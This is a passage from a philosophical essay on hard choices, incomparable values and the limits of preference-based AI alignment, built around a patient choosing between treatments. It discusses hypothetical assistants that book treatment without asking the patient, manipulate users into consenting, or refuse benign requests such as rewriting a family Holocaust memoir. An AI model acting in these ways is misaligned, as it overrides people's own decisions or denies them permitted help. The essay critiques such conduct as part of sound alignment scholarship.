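The project was to last a year and use simplified "toy" models. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes calls it "the first steps" towards AI that can support people in hard choices. These announcements include no test results. The most useful test would be whether the system can distinguish a hard choice from one where the options are nearly equal or the user just needs more information.

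Parity also complicates ranking, because the system cannot put all options that are on a par in the same tier. A and A+ are both on a par with B, but A+ is better than A. Laitinen and Sahlgren think a machine would need enormous datasets of judgements about pairs, because you cannot work out parity, any more than love, from separate facts about each party. That seems too pessimistic for the treatments. If every exchange rate from half a year to two years per point of mobility is reasonable, the scores for years and mobility are enough to produce this pattern. A+ is better than A at every rate, but neither is better than B at every rate.

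### Goodman's hard limit

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, had already used Chang's ideas to think about AI safety, as a way of finding the points in a system's development where people with different values need to be heard. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, drew a stronger conclusion, that parity puts some decisions permanently beyond AI. His argument has four steps:

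1. A machine learning system trains on an objective function, which turns everything good or bad about a result into a single number.
2. Of any two numbers, one is greater or they are equal.
3. Options on a par are neither better, worse nor equal.
4. So no objective function can represent a hard choice, and AI cannot resolve one.

Goodman applies this to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's objectives from their behaviour. If people face hard choices, Goodman says, there is no complete reward function for the machine to find. He adds that people often form a preference only when they have to choose. He quotes the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who report that people give systematically different answers when asked to choose between options than when asked to price them, although both methods should reveal the same preferences.

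Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions generally conflict: the algorithm's probabilities should be accurate for both sexes, good candidates should get the same average score whatever their sex, and so should poor candidates. Goodman concludes that rival definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. He writes that delegating the decision to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

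However, a conflict between conditions does not establish parity. The patient may still clearly prefer B even though no treatment on offer gives both eight years and a mobility of 7. Goodman would need to show that a slightly improved version of one definition of fairness still fails to beat its rival, but he does not. His argument also applies only to systems that reduce everything to one number, not to those that use several numbers and do not always combine them.

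Despite his criticism, Goodman is working with Russell. Oxford's Faculty of Law reports that the two men and Chang are involved in an early-stage project to develop personalised algorithms for senior military commanders that recognise the hard choices they face.

### Wang's Identification Problem

Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, agrees that AI agents cannot recognise hard choices but finds Chang's and Goodman's arguments unconvincing. Wang argues that neither Chang nor Goodman is specific enough about which systems they mean. Goodman discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning, and wrote before the release of ChatGPT. A good language model will now readily label a choice as hard and list the respects in which each option is better. Wang also thinks they define hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, which is unhelpful for machines that do not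 respond to reasons. They also never explain why a machine needs to recognise hard choices, even though people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Chang wants machines to stop and wait for human input, but a self-driving car that did so in traffic would be dangerous.

Wang starts instead from how AI agents pursue several objectives at once. One method is a weighted sum. The planning software in a self-driving car typically scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, multiplies the scores by weights, and adds them up. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims the weights are ethically correct. Because every path gets a single total, the software never treats two paths as incomparable.

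The other method is to find the Pareto front, which is the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of policies for sharing organs between regions. The researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances. They could rule out a policy if another was better in some respects and no worse in the rest, but left the final choice to policymakers.

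For the patient, the Pareto front of A, A+ and B consists of A+ and B. The front would be the same whether the patient preferred B, was indifferent between A+ and B, or found them incomparable. Pareto fronts also leave easy choices open. Suppose treatment C gives 7.9 years of life and full mobility, or (7.9, 10). Almost anyone choosing between A and C would give up five weeks of life to go from barely walking to being fully mobile, but both treatments are on the front because A gives slightly more time. A weighted sum ranks every pair of options, while a Pareto front fails to rank many pairs that people find easy. Neither method picks out the hard choices, which Wang calls the Identification Problem.

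Measuring an agent's hesitation does not solve the problem, because an agent that gives A and B a 50 per cent chance each might be treating them as equal or might lack information. Wang also gives little weight to a language model calling a choice hard, since the model is predicting what a decision-maker would say and has no stake in the decision. This objection seems less important if the model is advising the patient, who would benefit from a reliable warning of a hard choice whether or not the model had objectives of its own. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to give such warnings, but doubts that anyone could collect the data to train it.

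### Does it matter if machines miss hard choices?

Wang thinks the Identification Problem gets in the way of alignment. Developers need to weight values such as efficiency and fairness, but most moral theories do not specify exact weights. Wang calls this the blockage problem. More agreement would not solve it. Even if every expert in ethics were certain that several weightings were acceptable, a system with just one of them would treat as settled a choice that all the experts considered hard. Wang exempts pure utilitarianism and theories that rank principles in strict order of priority, as John Rawls did, because they supposedly leave no hard choices.

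Developers can still choose one of the acceptable weightings, and that may be enough for settling how much room a car should give a cyclist. The patient has more to lose, because if the assistant recommends B as the better treatment, the patient may never learn that choosing A would have been just as reasonable.

Wang's untrustworthiness problem draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. If the student had found the decision easy, we would think something was wrong with him and be reluctant to let him make important decisions for us. Wang thinks people may feel the same about AI agents that never find anything hard. But the student's ease would alarm us because it would suggest that he does not care about his mother or his country. A program's lack of hesitation is much weaker evidence about the quality of its decisions,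 since programs do not hesitate over anything. Wang admits that being unlike people is not in itself a fault and that older software has the same limitation, but thinks the limitation matters more as AI systems become more general and less closely supervised.

Wang adds that people's choices are unreliable training data when they may have picked arbitrarily. Wang suggests giving agents several reward models and counting one option as better only when all of them rank it higher. Even then, Wang doubts that an agent could resolve a hard choice the way people can, by changing what they care about.

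### Are hard choices just ignorance?

All this assumes that neither A nor B is better and that the two are not equal. Epistemicists think instead that one treatment is better or the two are exactly equal, and that the patient cannot tell which. On their view, a patient who says that A+ is not better than B has mistaken "I can't tell that it's better" for "it isn't better".

Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons. If you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, you are the judge of which tastes better to you right now. You may find that neither tastes better, and that whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. It is hard to see what fact you could be missing. But the patient has not yet lived either life, and could easily be wrong about them. For cases like this, Chang says people need only be certain enough to act, as someone can be sure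 enough that they turned off the kitchen lights without going back to check. She also says people need more certainty when more is at stake, which makes it harder for the patient to rule out ignorance.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The Case for Comparability*, argue that every comparative expression, including "better", works like "taller". On their view, if each of two things can be compared with itself for some quality, one must have at least as much of that quality as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In Defense of Value Incomparability*, reject one set of their arguments, which relies on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good.

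If epistemicism is true, a single utility function describes how good the options are, but the assistant does not know which one. Russell's approach suits this case well. Suppose the assistant thinks every exchange rate from half a year to two years per point of mobility is equally likely to be right. The average is 1.25 years, which gives expected scores of 10.5 for A, 11 for A+ and 11.75 for B. The assistant should recommend B, but should switch to A if A offered more than 15 extra months.

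However, a patient who does not know which treatment is better does not necessarily have a hidden preference. Even if one treatment is better, a patient who has thought carefully about both may still not prefer either. Epistemicism could therefore be right that the treatments' values are fully ranked while the patient's preferences remain incomplete.

### Are they just vagueness?

The philosopher John Broome thinks that hard choices arise because "better than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. On this view, one of "better", "worse" and "equally good" similarly applies to A and B, but it is indeterminate which. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, points out that the argument does not rule this out. The patient can rightly refuse to say that A+ is better than B even if that claim is not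 false.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He considers a series of treatments with a mobility of 2, each longer than the last. B is better than the shortest, and we can suppose that the longest are better than B. If some treatments in between are incomparable with B, it is false that B is better than them and false that they are better than B. But there is surely no exact length at which the treatments start to be better than B, so the upper end of this range must be vague. For a treatment in the vague part, it is false that B is better but not false that the treatment is better than B. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that in such a case the treatment is better than B, which contradicts the assumption that the case was vague. Since he thinks the vagueness is undeniable, he rejects incomparability.

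The argument depends entirely on the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found many counterexamples to it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also describes a formal model that includes both incommensurable options and vague comparisons. Vagueness is still the simpler explanation, though, because everyone already accepts that many words are vague. Chang mainly objects that vagueness would make hard choices too easy, since the patient could settle the matter by deciding how to use the word "better". This objection again raises the disputed judgement about tossing a coin.

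A vague "better than" would correspond to a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable way of making the phrase precise. If the acceptable exchange rates run from half a year to two years, A is better than B at rates below one year and worse at rates above it. Averaging the rates made sense when the assistant did not know the correct one, but it would no longer make sense if no single rate is correct. An assistant would still need to recognise borderline cases, so Wang's Identification Problem would remain in a slightly different form.

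Parity also rules out a single utility function, but it is less clear what should replace that function. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang argues that giving each option a range of values instead of one number is incompatible with parity, and offers a mathematical proof. A simple version of the range approach counts one option as better than another only if its whole range is higher. This version fails in the exchange-rate example, where A scores between 9 and 12 and A+ between 9.5 and 12.5. Because the ranges overlap, it does not count A+ as better than A, even though A+ scores higher at every rate.

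The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's version of parity, which is easier to reconcile with preference models. He says that two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. One patient could then prefer A and another B without either being mistaken, and each could have a complete ranking and an accurate utility function. So parity between values would not prove that anyone's preferences had gaps. But an assistant that knew only the second patient's utility function could not tell that patient that preferring A would have been just as reasonable.

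## The case that preferences leave out the reasons behind them

Suppose two patients both rank B first, A+ second and A last. Neither faces a hard choice, and the same utility function represents both their preferences. The first prefers B because it would let them wash, dress and leave the house without help, and the second because it would let them keep walking in the hills with friends. The hospital then offers to adapt the home of anyone who takes A+, so that they can wash, dress and go out alone in a wheelchair. A+ still scores (8.5, 2), but the first patient now has good reason to switch to it, since it offers independence and five and a half more years than B. The second patient does not, because the adaptations would not let them keep walking in the hills. An assistant that had only their rankings could not tell which patient to contact about the offer.

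Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences generally lose information in this way. On their account, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and a ranking records only the result. To extend someone's preferences to a new situation in a way the person would endorse, an assistant also needs those values and reasons.

### Four theses about preferences

They describe preferentism as a cluster of four theses, and note that most approaches to alignment assume at least two:

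1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

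Someone can accept some of these and reject others. Russell, for example, thinks people often fail to act on their preferences, but he still makes satisfying those preferences the machine's only objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four as general accounts. Apart from its demand for a complete ranking, their main objection to expected utility theory is that it takes people's basic preferences as given. The theory doesn't help people decide whether to value animals' lives, or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

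In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far alignment research relies on preferences. They began with four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treated values as a central topic. They read these by hand, checking whether each paper treated value as one thing or several, whether it treated values as measurable, and whether it built on utility theory. So few papers defined values that they soon began checking for a definition too. Most of the 94 gave none and used preferences as a stand-in for values.

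The review may exaggerate how preferentist the field is. All four starting papers concern training models on human feedback, so the papers citing them were likely to share that approach. The sample also includes nothing published after 2024. The review is still good evidence that influential researchers used "values" and "preferences" almost interchangeably. Smart and colleagues also worry about developers replacing human raters with language models, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values a system learns.

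### Thin preferences and thick values

Philosophers call a concept thin if it evaluates something without describing it much. "Good" and "preferred" are both thin. A preference, whether it is a choice, a liking or a considered judgement, shows only that one option ranks above another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, cruelty or health, both describe and evaluate. "Independence" is thick for the first patient because it gives a reason for choosing B and partly describes what the patient's days would be like.

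Applying a thick concept can take several steps. To judge whether an action is helpful, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and then whether the action brought them closer to it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, you have to compare it with what its field already knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people cannot observe such values directly.

Russell's preferences over complete futures can distinguish A+ with an adapted home from A+ without one, but a function that can rank anything is hard to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples more, but the purchases fit equally well with a utility function that gives 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to everything else. That function gives no basis for predicting what the person will buy next week. Learning from behaviour requires ruling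 out such functions, and one way to do that is to know what sorts of reasons people act on.

Ordinary reward functions have nearly the opposite problem. They add up a score for each moment, so they cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier, so designers would have to include that history in the description of every later moment.

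### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure for each value scores or ranks the options.
2. **Commensurate.** The person weighs these results against each other in the circumstances. This produces an overall ranking, which may have gaps.
3. **Decide.** The person chooses an action or plan that fits the ranking, gaps included.

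Take the patient who wants independence, and suppose years of life are their only other concern. Evaluation gives the following:

| | A | A+ | B | A+ with adapted home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 | 8.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Can wash, dress and go out alone | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Without the adapted home, the patient has to weigh years against independence, and their choice can depend on their circumstances. If they live alone, they might put independence first and choose B. If they are about to move in with a daughter who is glad to help, they might put years first and choose A+. Or they might be unable to decide which matters more, and so prefer A+ to A but rank neither against B. They could then rule out A, but would have to choose between A+ and B in some other way.

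With the adapted home, A+ matches B on independence and gives more years, so it is better however the patient weighs independence against years. An assistant that had stored the two evaluations could work this out without asking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues intend this as a model of how people decide, and accept that habit often lets people skip stages. They think researchers could build one version with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each value. The second stage might then put independence strictly first, or require at least two years of life and then maximise independence. Learning the concepts themselves would be harder, because a person's decisions may not contain enough information to identify them. Language models offer some help, since they have learned from text how people use words like "helpful". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would build that knowledge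 into a structured model of human reasoning, because they do not think language models alone are good models of people.

### Could reasons be features of a richer model?

A preferentist can accept all this and model both patients correctly by adding independence to the first patient's utility function and being able to walk in the hills to the other's. Suppose independence is worth six extra years to the first patient. Then A has a utility of 8, A+ has 8.5, B has 9 and A+ with an adapted home has 14.5. For the other patient, the adapted home adds nothing, so B still ranks highest.

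Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three answers to this reply. First, the function still ranks every pair of options, so it cannot represent a patient who is undecided. Second, it contains no justification for the trade-offs. Third, treating values as features risks oversimplifying them, because it takes a lot of reasoning to apply a value like helpfulness.

The last answer is the weakest, since utility theory does not limit how complicated a feature can be, and a neural network could compute a complicated one. The missing justification matters more. Perhaps the patient values independence at six years because they dread being a burden on their daughter. If she convinces them that they would not be a burden, that number should fall. A preferentist can add the burden on the daughter as another feature, and keep adding features this way, but only after someone has understood the patient's reasons.

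The same difficulty affects the choice of questions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, you have to ask about particular trade-offs, such as truth against kindness, which you would not know to ask about unless you already understood what integrity was. Nobody would ask the first patient about adapted homes without suspecting that they cared about independence. So the preferentist is right that a utility function can include reasons, at least for a person whose ranking is complete. But whoever picks the features then largely determines how the person's values extend to new cases, and the preference data only set the weights.

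### Norms for a role

Even if a machine models someone's preferences well, satisfying them might be the wrong goal. Preferences change, and later ones are not always better informed. People also get used to what they can have, so a patient who has spent years in bed may stop wanting to walk. An assistant cannot tell from the preferences alone whether it should serve the old wish or the new one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that RLHF already works more like this than its developers admit. Raters usually judge which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would enjoy more, so their choices are evidence about a standard. For narrow jobs such as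 buying groceries or planning a trip, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function, because people are generally willing to trade quality for cost or time for comfort.

In their view, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulation, and it may refuse to help the person harm others. Such an assistant would explain A+ and B to the patient, describe daily life with each, and let the patient choose.

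Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people a system affects should negotiate its norms. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to combine everyone's preferences. If those people cannot all negotiate, developers could use norms that the group would have agreed to. This would make the proposal practical, but would also give developers a lot of power to decide what other people would have accepted.

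Wang objects that the norms of a role produce hard choices too. Suppose the patient asks the assistant not to mention survival figures, but is about to choose A, believing it gives fifteen years. A good assistant respects such requests, but it also makes sure that people know the facts when they choose. It can stay neutral between A and B, but it must still decide whether to mention the figures. The hospital could agree a rule in advance, such as asking the patient once more whether they want to hear them. This would make the assistant's behaviour predictable and give patients something to challenge. It would not show that the other course was worse, so Wang's objection holds against anyone who hopes that role norms will eliminate hard choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues need only the weaker claim that people can agree on how an assistant should behave when it faces a hard choice.

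### Do written principles do better?

Developers already write norms for their models in documents called constitutions or model specifications, which they use in training. These documents can give reasons and use thick concepts freely. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the principles in these documents conflict.

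The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflicted. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one example, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph without caveats promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

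Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). In a varied set of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Disagreement between companies' models could just reflect different instructions, so Zhang and colleagues looked separately at five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied.

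| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models complied | No model clearly complied |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the five | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers and none of them complies with the specification, there may be no answer that does. Zhang and colleagues found cases where one principle required models to assume that users have good intentions, while others required them to avoid helping with harm. If a request had both legitimate and dangerous uses, a model would break one of these principles whether it answered or refused.

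Other scenarios showed that the specification's wording was too loose. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer because the specification did not distinguish a useful refusal from a bare one. Any two judges agreed only 68 to 77 per cent of the time. In one case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge approved because they thought the refusal protected the user's real interests, while another thought it broke the rules because the family owned the story and could do what they liked with it.

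The scenarios were designed to make principles conflict, so these figures do not show how often that happens in ordinary use. People also did not do the judging. Even in these scenarios, all five models complied in three quarters of the random sample, so the specification gave workable guidance in most conflicts. Its failures were concentrated where the models disagreed, so its writers can use disagreement to find passages that need attention.

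Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, thinks better drafting cannot remove the underlying problem. A constitution that requires a model to be helpful and harmless does not determine which principle takes priority when the two conflict, so the model learns an unstated weighting of them in training. Spizzirri considers this worse than an explicit formula in one respect, because even the designers cannot read the weighting. Using a Pareto front only postpones the problem, because a system that acts still has to apply some weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person.

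Spizzirri's argument is against specifications that stay fixed while the system changes the world around them, not against specifications in general. For example, an assistant might learn to get users' consent before acting, and later become so good at building rapport that users agree to things they would otherwise have refused. It would still be following the rule as written, but "consent" would no longer protect what it was supposed to protect.

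The argument about conflicts establishes less than Spizzirri suggests. Principles leave some decisions open, and a system that acts has to make them, but those decisions need not be arbitrary or rely on a common scale. A judge can put a patient's privacy ahead of a relative's wish to know, and give reasons that fit the case, without measuring privacy and knowledge on the same scale. Whether anyone can codify that kind of judgement is a separate question.

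### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose an approach between preferences and written principles. Their broader aim is to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. They worry that values change as they pass from users to platforms to investors. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and quarterly revenue for its investors.

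Critics object that preference models mix values with everything else that affects choice. Someone who puts career before family looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction, or ask what people would want if fully informed, but then they need a view about which influences to exclude, and the preferences do not supply one.

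Plain text has a different weakness, which is that it can be ambiguous. If a student asks a system meant to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" fits all three. When organisers ask the public for values, some people reply with slogans like "Family Values", which may express a personal commitment or just political loyalty.

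A thick model of value places limits on what can count as a value and how values relate, but leaves open which ones people hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without dictating what they say. They describe four ways to add this structure:

- **Restrict the subject matter.** A model might exclude aims that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.
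- **Require a connection to real life.** A rule might count as a norm only if a community actually accepts it, and a value only if someone has relied on it in a real moral situation.
- **Test for basic fitness.** Honesty tends to be useful to many people in many situations, while a passing fashion does not.
- **Require a demonstrable improvement.** A new value might correct an omission in an old one. When honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first.

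If the first patient said that they valued their health, an assistant using a thick model would ask what they meant. It might learn that they cared more about getting through the day unaided than about living as long as possible. The assistant needed to know this when the hospital offered to adapt homes.

These limits are not neutral either, because somebody has to decide that wealth is only a means and that a fad is not a value, and people will disagree. The advantage over "corrected" preferences is that these decisions are explicit and open to challenge. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

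### The moral graph experiment

Their main example is an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, reported in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January had. Participants then discussed with a GPT-4 chatbot what an AI should consider in replying.

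The chatbot tried to find out what people pay attention to when they make choices that matter to them, rather than just their opinions. It kept only considerations that people valued for their own sake. When choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second reflects something you value. The chatbot summarised the results on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card about honesty might describe matching claims to the evidence, while another might describe speaking from the heart. About 97 per cent of participants got a card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

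GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the situation it applied to. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes.

The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, to find the leading values for each situation. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. It rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method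 can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand, although it is only one example.

Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed people where their own value had ended up, next to one that others considered wiser and one they considered less wise, and 89 per cent thought its place was fair. These figures are impressive for such divisive questions, but GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the method might work less well in very different cultures.

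The graph answers part of Spizzirri's challenge. When two values conflict, participants can endorse a third that explains how to balance them, so the trade-off appears on a card that people can read and dispute. But the researchers found no agreed balance in about 4 per cent of cases, and left those conflicts out of the graph for the AI model to handle at its own discretion. For conflicts that are really about power, they suggest voting or giving different groups different models.

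They did not train a model on the graph in this study. One method they propose is to write a response based on each value, order the responses by the values' positions in the graph, and train a reward model on the resulting pairs. The graph would still show people the reasons, but the reward model would learn only which response ranked higher.

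## The case that choosing for oneself is not one more preference

Suppose the AI assistant has correctly learned how the patient ranks the treatments and why. It works out that the patient would choose B, fills in the forms and books a bed. The patient first hears about this when the hospital rings to confirm the date. They have the treatment they would have picked, yet many people would say the assistant wronged them. If so, respecting someone's choices takes more than bringing about what they prefer.

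### Getting it right without asking

Philosophers usually define paternalism as acting against someone's will for that person's own good. The assistant did not act against the patient's will, so this definition does not explain what went wrong. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes two kinds of case that the definition misses. In the first, the person has no view yet. A doctor who operates on a stroke patient before he has heard that he needs surgery is still being paternalistic. In the second, the helper does what the person wants only by luck. Ernest badly wants his friend Sabina to help pay off his debts but hasn't yet asked her. She starts paying them without considering whether he would want her to. Her attitude is paternalistic even though she is doing what he wants.

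The assistant has a better excuse than Sabina, since it booked B because the patient would want it. Groll argues that even acting on someone's wishes because they are that person's wishes can be disrespectful. His stroke patient, Bob, understands that he needs a feeding tube to survive but refuses it because he thinks the operation is not worth the risk. One doctor might weigh Bob's refusal against the medical benefits and decide that the refusal matters more. Another might treat the refusal as settling the matter. Both leave Bob alone because he said no, but the first would have operated if the benefits had been somewhat greater. Groll calls Bob's will "substantially decisive" for the first doctor and "structurally decisive" for the second, and a competent patient can expect the second kind of respect. The wishes of a patient who is not competent still count, but as one consideration to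 weigh against others.

The assistant might say that the patient would have agreed if asked. Doctors rely on this reasoning when an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers two objections to relying on hypothetical consent. One is that hypothetical consent is not consent, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. The other is that hypothetical consent adds nothing, because the patient's reasons for consenting, that she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about, already justify the transfusion.

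Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter, because people want two things from autonomy. One is non-alienation, which means that what happens to them fits their deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means that the decision is theirs. Knowing what someone would have agreed to can secure non-alienation but not sovereignty. Nobody can ask the unconscious patient, so fitting her commitments is the best anyone can do. But the patient choosing between A and B is awake, so their assistant made a decision that was theirs to make, even though the treatment suits them.

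### The Kantian objection

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person's capacity to reason and set goals merely as a means. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, applies this principle to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's objectives while remaining uncertain about them. Wright welcomes the proposal but thinks machines should model people as agents who can act for moral reasons and choose their own ends, not as maximisers of preferences over future lives.

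Wright gives the example of someone who refuses a treatment they need because they fear the pain, even though they know it would be best for them overall. On the economic account, Wright says, this has to be a mistake that better information would correct, whereas a Kantian can say that the person is giving in to fear. An AI agent that satisfied preferences might conclude that the person "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate them into having it. If the person strongly objected to manipulation, the agent would at best treat them like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian agent would first respect the refusal, then help the person overcome the fear.

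Part of this is unfair to Russell. He wants machines to have a model of how people fail to act on their preferences, and that model could include fear. Such a machine could recognise that the patient knows what is best but is too frightened to do it. It might also offer the same help as a Kantian agent, such as pain relief or a talk with someone who has had the treatment. The two would differ if the help failed and the patient, now calm and well informed, still refused. The Kantian agent would accept the refusal, while the preference-satisfying agent would have to weigh the benefits of the treatment against the harm of overriding the patient.

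Kantians also have to say what counts as a person's will. The frightened patient wants to be well but refuses what would make them well. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, points out that someone may choose one thing while preferring another, and might prefer a third if they lost some false belief. He proposes respecting both choices and preferences, giving some priority to informed and coherent preferences. An assistant that followed this advice would still need a good model of the patient's preferences, but it could not treat the patient's choice merely as evidence of those preferences.

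### Procedures and participation

John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, relies less on a theory of rational agency. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he bases an alternative to preference-based ethics on the plurality of values, the procedures by which people reach decisions, and participation in those decisions.

Tasioulas compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. Most people want the most accurate diagnosis and don't much mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. Sentencing by a robot judge seems to lose something, even if the sentences are less biased and more consistent. A human judge is a fellow citizen, answers for the decision, and can give reasons that the defendant can follow. Tasioulas thinks these are reasons to leave the final decision to people even when there is a single correct sentence. When several options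 are reasonable and none is best, he sees a further reason to let people decide, because they express and develop their characters by choosing.

The patient's case includes both kinds of decision. The patient has every reason to want the most accurate machine for diagnosing the illness and estimating how many years each treatment is likely to give. Choosing between eight years with little walking and three active years is the sort of decision through which people develop their characters. An assistant can therefore provide the diagnosis and the estimates without taking over the choice that matters to autonomy.

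Participation matters to Tasioulas because he thinks living well consists of successfully engaging in valuable activities. He does not think well-being is an end state, such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, that someone could receive passively. A government could produce such a state by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. For the same reason, he doubts that a universal basic income would make up for the loss of work to automation.

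Tasioulas disagrees with preferentism about patients who are content to have everything arranged for them. A preference model gives no reason to involve such a patient, but on Tasioulas's account the patient is still missing part of a good life. His view therefore lets someone else's theory of well-being contradict a contented patient's own judgement, which is an odd result for a defence of autonomy. Claims about sovereignty avoid this problem, because a patient can decline to use their authority without losing it.

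Tasioulas does not say that human choice must always take priority. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein want algorithms to reduce "noise", or unwanted variation between decision-makers such as judges. Tasioulas replies that some of this variation may be reasonable. A judge deciding bail, for example, should consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused, as well as the risk of absconding or reoffending. But he accepts that courts also have reason to treat like cases alike, and that there may be no single best balance. The patient's decision is easier in this respect, because two patients with the same prognosis can choose differently without being unfair to anyone.

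### Commitment and self-creation

So far, the patient has had a preference that the assistant could predict. If A and B are on a par, the patient may have no preference until they choose. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. "Given" reasons, such as the five extra years of life that favor A, do not depend on a person's will. People create "will-based" reasons by committing themselves to something, which Chang thinks they can do when their given reasons are on a par.

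If the given reasons favour neither treatment, the patient might commit to an active life, putting their will behind that feature of B. This commitment creates a new reason to choose B, and B may become the treatment they have most reason to choose. Another patient in the same position might commit to being around as their grandchildren grow up, and then have most reason to choose A, without either patient being mistaken. Chang thinks such choices help make each of them the particular agent they are.

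Chang compares a commitment in this sense to stipulating what a word means, because stipulating a meaning presupposes that you have the power to give the word that meaning. She argues that beliefs, desires and intentions can't explain such a commitment. It differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it and the person can withdraw it a moment later. It also isn't a plan that binds the person's future choices.

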